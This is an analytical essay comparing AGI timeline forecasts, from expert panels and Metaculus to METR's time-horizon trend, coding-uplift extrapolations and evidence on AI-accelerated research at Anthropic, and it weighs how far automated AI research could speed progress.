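This is only an approximation, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members, who put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance of its arriving by 2050, if it does come, at 50%, 90% and 20%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' overall estimates for AGI by 2050 are about 48%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 48%. If the real experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest,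 as seems likely, the true median for all the experts could be some years earlier than 2057.

Another complication is that the Institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and when. This spares the Institute from judging whether AGI has arrived, but someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will take three more years to agree should answer 2043.

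The same device caused confusion over the panel's first report, in which the Institute said the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated this claim. But panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, so someone certain that progress will be slow would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of their colleagues to see it as rapid. The Institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question, by contrast, asks panelists for a probability.

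The panel expects AI to keep improving at programming, despite its late date for AGI. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups therefore expect about twenty years between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that can do every desk job well.

The experts also disagree with one another. In the first report, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

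### Metaculus

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and its main AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. To count as AGI, a single system must hold a two-hour conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many fields, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. Metaculus also has a question about "weak" AGI, which doesn't require a robot.

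In February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 their median estimate was fifty years away. Over the year to February 2026, however, the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later.

80,000 Hours thinks this definition is both too strict and too lenient. An AI that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't put the model car together. But a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because it couldn't work on a long project or have an original scientific idea. Metaculus's 2033 and LEAP's 2050 are therefore forecasts of different events.

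### Why are the panels so far from the people closest to the work?

Forecasters disagree partly because they define the milestone differently. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is about AI that can replace AI researchers. LEAP's AGI must also be able to replace good professionals in every other desk job, and HLMI must be able to do physical work such as bricklaying as well.

But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The Project's TED-AI has to match top experts, a higher standard than LEAP's 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of meeting LEAP's standard by 2039. LEAP's conditions on price, availability and agreement might add a few years, but hardly decades.

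Forecasts depend heavily on who makes them. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts must account for some of the difference, but Samotsvety's members had also chosen to follow AI closely. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus, too, attracts people unusually interested in AI.

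*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and academia, and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

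Staff at AI companies, like the heads of those companies, may expect more from AI because they know more about it or because optimists choose such jobs. They also see AI do unusually well at their own kind of work. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of American adults said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. A programmer who has had that experience may well overestimate how soon a nurse or a diplomat will have it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so short-range predictions don't yet show which group to trust.

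Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and this can produce late dates for AGI. People have worked on AI for about 70 years without building AGI. Given only that fact, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success at 1 in 72 in the next year, about 25% by 2050, and 50% by about 2097. A sensible forecaster then moves the date earlier to allow for recent progress, but may not move it far enough. The rule treats 1960 and 2026 as equally good chances to succeed, although developers now have vastly more computing power and money. Still, LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts did, so reliance on base rates is probably not the main reason that the panel's dates are late.

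LEAP's eighth wave also closed almost six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. A panel surveyed now would probably give earlier dates, but perhaps not much earlier. LEAP asked the same people in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and farming at level 9. Over those nine months of rapid progress, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

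## Why do some forecasters expect AGI within a few years?

Most people who expect AGI within a few years are extrapolating trends. AI companies keep putting more resources into their systems, and the systems keep completing longer software tasks. These forecasters argue that if this continues for another year or two, a leading AI company will have an Automated Coder, a system that could do all of the company's programming. Whether AGI would follow quickly is a separate question, which depends on how much an Automated Coder would speed up research.

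### What companies put in

The oldest input is computing power, or "compute", which lets developers train larger models on more data. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. Forecasters multiply the two gains and call the product "effective compute". If a company uses four times as much compute as last year, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

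In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. This works best on problems whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. Developers also turn models into agents by giving them tools and letting them act, look at the result and act again. An agent can run its own code and find its mistakes, so it can finish jobs that the model could never get right in one attempt.

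Some of the recent growth may be a one-off. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's compute, the company can increase it fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once it uses half, the company can only double it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Others expected reinforcement learning to produce a sudden leap. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for one, but found that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. This mildly supports extrapolating from the trend, which sped up but otherwise held despite a big change in the inputs.

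An earlier method forecast when advanced AI would arrive by comparing the compute needed to train it with computation in biology. In a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Her lowest "biological anchor" was the computation a human brain performs by age 32, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds). Her highest was all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors in between came from estimates of how much training a brain-sized neural network would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, projected improvements in algorithms, chip prices and budgets, and calculated when somebody could afford the training. Her median was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040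 in 2022. The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depended heavily on the weights. Developers have since used more than 10²⁴ operations to train models without building AGI.

### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure based on what existing AI can do, unlike biological anchors. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing.

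METR therefore starts by timing people on each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

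Each AI then attempts every task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where a depends on how capable the AI is and b on how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t that makes the right-hand side zero. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of length halves the odds of success. An AI with even odds at four hours has odds of 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so this AI has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of only one.

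A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI can work alone. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every four-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR times people who are new to the task, so "four hours" means four hours for a freelancer or new hire. Someone who knows the project might need much less time.

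| AI | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

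The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A seven-month doubling time makes the horizon 3.3 times longer each year, while an 89-day doubling time makes it about 17 times longer each year.

In January, Cotra guessed that the longest AI time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon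 still doubles every 3.6 months. The slowdown in reinforcement learning has evidently not arrived yet.

These long horizons are uncertain. Before November, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could already do most of its tasks. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The November version adds much longer tasks, which makes Astra's figure hard to compare with the earlier ones.

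For forecasting, though, an error in the length of the time horizons matters less than an error in their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate. The doubling time would still be wrong if METR's stronger programmers tended to take the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should.

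### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Model originally used this trend to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Each forecaster chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model then estimated how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon, and when a company would have that much. It uses effective compute instead of counting months because the inputs may not keep growing at the same rate. Chip purchases could slow, for example, while AI could start to speed up the search for better algorithms.

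A simplified calculation shows which inputs matter. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that takes eleven doublings, or 44 months if each takes four months and about 60 months if each takes five and a half. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from five and a half months to four in April, according to the AI Futures Project. He also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each.

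In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A one-year horizon might be too short because METR's tasks are self-contained, while an engineer's job includes knowing things like why a colleague wrote something oddly three years ago. A much shorter horizon could also be enough, because managers already divide large projects into pieces that take a person a week.

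Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve, and some expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year project, because both need the same skills of planning, keeping notes and noticing mistakes. An AI that matched people at tasks of every length would also have no finite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then.

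If each of the eleven doublings takes four months, they take 44 months in total. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to 27 months, and if each takes 10% more, it rises to 74. After three doublings, however, the faster path is only about a month ahead of the steady one, which is far too little to see in data this noisy. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. It has also seen no sign of a slowdown, but neither finding is much help in predicting the next eleven doublings.

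The human times may not be a good scale for difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay regular beyond the 30 hours or so that METR's tasks then covered. Horizons could shoot up with little improvement in AI if difficulty levels off again, or stall if it rises steeply.

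*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes this further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer has equal degrees, so it is hard to establish that AI is "improving exponentially" at all. This is a good reason to distrust claims about a curve's inherent shape, but forecasters can still use any measure that rises predictably, as long as they know which value corresponds to the milestone. The time horizon has risen predictably enough, but nobody knows which value corresponds to an Automated Coder.

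### Kokotajlo's calculation

This is the main reason Lifland and colleagues came to prefer coding uplift in August. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the gain is uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes this gain doubles at regular intervals.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same rise takes about 15 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027.

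The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Uplift now | Uplift needed | Months per doubling | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 20 | 5 | May 2028 |
| Faster doubling | 2 | 20 | 3.5 | November 2027 |
| Slower doubling | 2 | 20 | 10 | Early 2030 |
| Higher requirement | 2 | 32 | 5 | September 2028 |
| More uplift now | 4 | 20 | 5 | September 2027 |
| Less uplift now | 1.2 | 20 | 5 | May 2029 |
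| Almost no uplift now | 1.04 | 20 | 5 | April 2030 |

The requirement of 32 is the full model's median. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because AI can do coding tasks in less efficient ways than people would. Using 20 instead of 32 moves the date by only four months. By contrast, forecasters who use time horizons can't say whether the required horizon is a week, a year or infinite.

Uplift also reflects some of the messiness of real work that METR's tasks leave out. An engineer who works twice as fast with AI is doing a real job, with old code and unclear instructions.

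The third method extrapolates revenue. Lifland and colleagues relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to a general index of AI capability, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company can spare for its customers. Lifland and colleagues give uplift the most weight.

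Each author combined the three methods and then adjusted the result for factors the model leaves out. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and they predate the group's November shift to earlier dates.

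The authors were encouraged that the three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. But each forecaster guessed the inputs to all three methods, and the authors admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs for uplift. The agreement shows that each forecaster's beliefs are consistent, but it is much weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

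### How much does AI really speed up programmers?

The uplift of 2 is a compromise between very different estimates. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive on average. A METR study published in February found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2.

There are good reasons to distrust self-reports. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools of that time are long out of date, but the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

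METR thinks its later study erred in the other direction, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Its participants also didn't work at a leading AI company, where staff may have better models and more practice. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work overall, which implies a higher figure for coding alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later suggested that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at the company, which would be surprising if coding uplift were still near 1.2.

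As the table shows, the present level affects the forecast less than one might expect. Even METR's lowest figure delays the Automated Coder only until 2030, if the gain keeps doubling every five months. The self-reports matter more for the doubling time, which comes largely from them. Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain, the amount above 1, rose twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, or about one doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

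The forecasters reply that a constant bias doesn't affect the doubling time. If Anthropic's staff always reported three times the true gain, the true gains would be 0.083 and 1, still a twelvefold rise. The true uplift in April would then be 2, the same as Kokotajlo's estimate for August.

This works only if the bias stayed the same. Coding agents became hugely popular over those seven months, and staff enthusiasm may have grown faster than productivity. Staff may also have started to count work they wouldn't have done without AI, such as an extra chart that took two minutes and would once have taken a day. Someone who produces ten of these charts has saved ten days on paper, but hasn't finished the main project ten days sooner. A doubling time based on two surveys at one company is weak evidence for a date, and a doubling time of ten months would be easy to defend.

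### Tidy tasks and untidy jobs

Both methods also assume that AI will improve at the hard parts of a programmer's job as well as the easy ones. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI doesn't speed up limit the total uplift. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous but doesn't help with the other 10%, the job still takes a tenth of the original time, so uplift can't exceed 10. To reach 20, AI has to speed up more than 95% of the work. Uplift could therefore double on schedule for a year and then stall well below the level that Kokotajlo requires.

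The tasks that are hard for AI are mostly those where a computer can't check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, which are easy to check and which companies have deliberately targeted. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in METR's original data succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, and says AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

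Those models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

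Forecasters who expect AGI soon reply that AI lags on messy work but is improving. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the time horizons were very different. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of the size of the gap. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on real work, compared with about forty on METR's tasks. The difference is 3.7 doublings, so if the horizon on real work also doubles about every four months, it is roughly fifteen months behind, and an Automated Coder that looked likely in mid-2028 would arrive in the second half of 2029. The comparison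 is crude because the two sets of tasks have little in common, but a delay of that size would still leave the date within a few years.

The AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people, on the grounds that it is unrealistic for a few tasks to stay out of reach forever. That is plausible in the long run, but Kokotajlo's date requires AI to master the last few per cent of the work by 2028. Trend data can't yet show whether it will. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on work that is hard to check will remain difficult to establish, so forecasters have the least data on the tasks that could delay an Automated Coder.

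## Could AI that does AI research bring superintelligence within a year or two?

A company with an Automated Coder could still be many years from superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence by 2028 think AI will close that gap by improving itself, as Good imagined. Data centres take a long time to build, so their forecast depends heavily on whether this feedback loop can speed up without many more chips.

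It can speed up only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, E is the effort put into improving them, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose AI does the research, so that better algorithms increase E in proportion to A^k. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λk − β). Each improvement brings the next one sooner if λk is greater than β, but progress slows if λk is less than β, even though AI is doing the work.

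Small differences in these numbers can change the timeline by years. In a hypothetical case, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and each later doubling needs 1.8 times as much research as the one before. The first ten doublings take 29 months if each one lets AI do 2.2 times as much research in the same time, but thirteen years if each lets it do only 1.5 times as much.

### What METR found at Anthropic

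The best outside evidence on the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff didn't try those models themselves.

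Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company gained about as many points in one year as in the previous two. These scores include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace.

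The 1.9 figure depends a good deal on how the data is analysed. Other reasonable choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says that last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Most of the staff involved settled on "around twice" the old pace, but said they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can mark.

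METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to people's invention of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

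AI is also still some way from running the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", or early hints that it soon could, and METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next twelve months.

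Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of several possible bottlenecks, to avoid releasing information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but later arguments rely most on the 80% figure, which outsiders cannot check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

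METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. This makes it less likely that METR simply absorbed the company's enthusiasm, since a company that wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to publish the more modest version.

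### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates how much more by assuming that capability depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and better algorithms. Training compute didn't grow faster than before, so better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. Suppose compute used to contribute one point of progress a month and algorithms two. To double the total from three to six, algorithms must now contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now contribute 3 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

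She then assumes that new algorithms come from researchers' labour and compute for experiments, and that these matter about equally. She uses a formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas, in which progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. She also assumes that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.

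Her last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more labour after some months than it did at the start. This brings her estimate to about ten times the labour, a figure she calls very uncertain. She means that each researcher gets ten working days for every calendar day, not that each has nine assistants, who would get in one another's way.

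Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the starting figure. The table applies the formula to other estimates of the overall pace, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that training compute previously supplied between a third and a half of all progress.

| Overall pace | Source of the estimate | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 1.5–1.6 | 2–3 times |
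| 1.4 | All developers' models | 1.6–1.8 | About 3 times |
| 1.7 | AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic | 2.1–2.4 | 4–6 times |
| 2 | METR's main estimate | 2.5–3 | 6–9 times |
| 3 | High figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 4–5 | 16–25 times |

Cotra notes that ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said AI made their work about twelve times faster. This agreement offers only limited reassurance. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic survey and found it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had wanted to know what Anthropic asked its staff and how long they spent answering.

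Counting code avoids relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if today's code is as good and as concise as the old code. Kwa (2026) acknowledges that some of his colleagues disagree. His result supports a big effect, but its lower bound of two is far below a tenfold gain.

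### Would the gains keep feeding themselves?

Cotra's figure describes the present. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the whole feedback loop, which Davidson breaks into three stages. More capable AI gives a company more research labour, the added labour increases its total research effort, and that effort makes the AI more capable again.

He changed his mind most about how much labour each gain in capability provides. Over the past year, Anthropic's models improved about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate. METR's findings imply that this produced far more extra labour than he would have expected, so he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.

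He changed his view only slightly on whether labour turns into research effort. Even a good idea is worth little until somebody tests it, and tests need chips. Most AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time that experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes the extreme assumption that only experiment compute counts as research effort. On that assumption, k is zero when the stock of chips is fixed, and adding AI labour does not help.

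Anthropic's acceleration counts against that extreme view. But Davidson finds a milder version more plausible, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test that. He also notes that some new algorithms may work, or show their worth, only in very large training runs. A company couldn't discover these algorithms by thinking harder about small runs.

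He slightly raised his estimate of how much research effort in turn improves AI capability. Some of the late-2025 speed-up apparently came without extra effort, which suggests that progress was easier than he had thought. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to believe instead that research effort produces more progress than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew unusually fast.

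Overall, Davidson came to see an intelligence explosion as moderately more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way". Full automation would make AI progress much faster even if progress didn't keep accelerating. So a company could fully automate its research in 2027, make very rapid progress for a few years, and still not have superintelligence by 2028.

### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

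Eighty per cent of a doubling is a speed-up of between 1.7 and 1.8 times, depending on whether one adds or multiplies the causes. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. That put Anthropic five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario, which had seemed aggressive when they published it. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November below 4%.

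They responded with several quick calculations of when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
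| Use Davidson's simple model of a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The straight-line calculation is the most persuasive because it doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. It assumes that AI's research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, keeps improving at its recent pace with no further boost from automation. Even then, AI would surpass the best human researchers before the end of 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and similarly projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

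The February date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues threw out every run that didn't match the present, and with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one in twenty-five survived. The surviving runs have unusual inputs, which may just compensate for the error if the model's structure is wrong. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own. When the group also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2, the date moved later.

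They tried changing their model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion about why it was wrong. Most of the six rows depend on the same few months of data from Anthropic, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence.

A surprise this big should also raise some doubt about the measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster really gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 10% if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should put the chance at 20% (0.024 ÷ 0.12). Lifland and colleagues went much further, so they must have trusted METR a lot or not trusted their own model much. There were reasons for both. Mowshowitz says that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only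 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the surprise wasn't limited to one forecasting model.

### Is it the researchers or the chips?

Tadepalli's first objection is that METR's findings concern only AI research, and it would hold even if every number in the report were right. People with long timelines mostly expect the obstacles to be in other fields, where data are hard to collect. An AI that invents a better training method still needs data to train on, and nobody has a large collection of diplomatic negotiations with each move reliably graded.

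The usual reply is that enough progress in AI research will solve the data problem too. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that automated research would compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, possibly as early as 2027. Better algorithms might well learn from far fewer examples, as people do, but this is a prediction about future algorithms, and METR's report doesn't support it. Tadepalli is right that estimating a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on more than the evidence from Anthropic.

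His next objection is about the cause of the speed-up. METR ruled out training compute but not compute for experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend, which Tadepalli thinks is very unlikely. When researchers become more productive, each chip they use to test ideas becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would be foolish not to give them more. It probably had the money to do so. Todd observed earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

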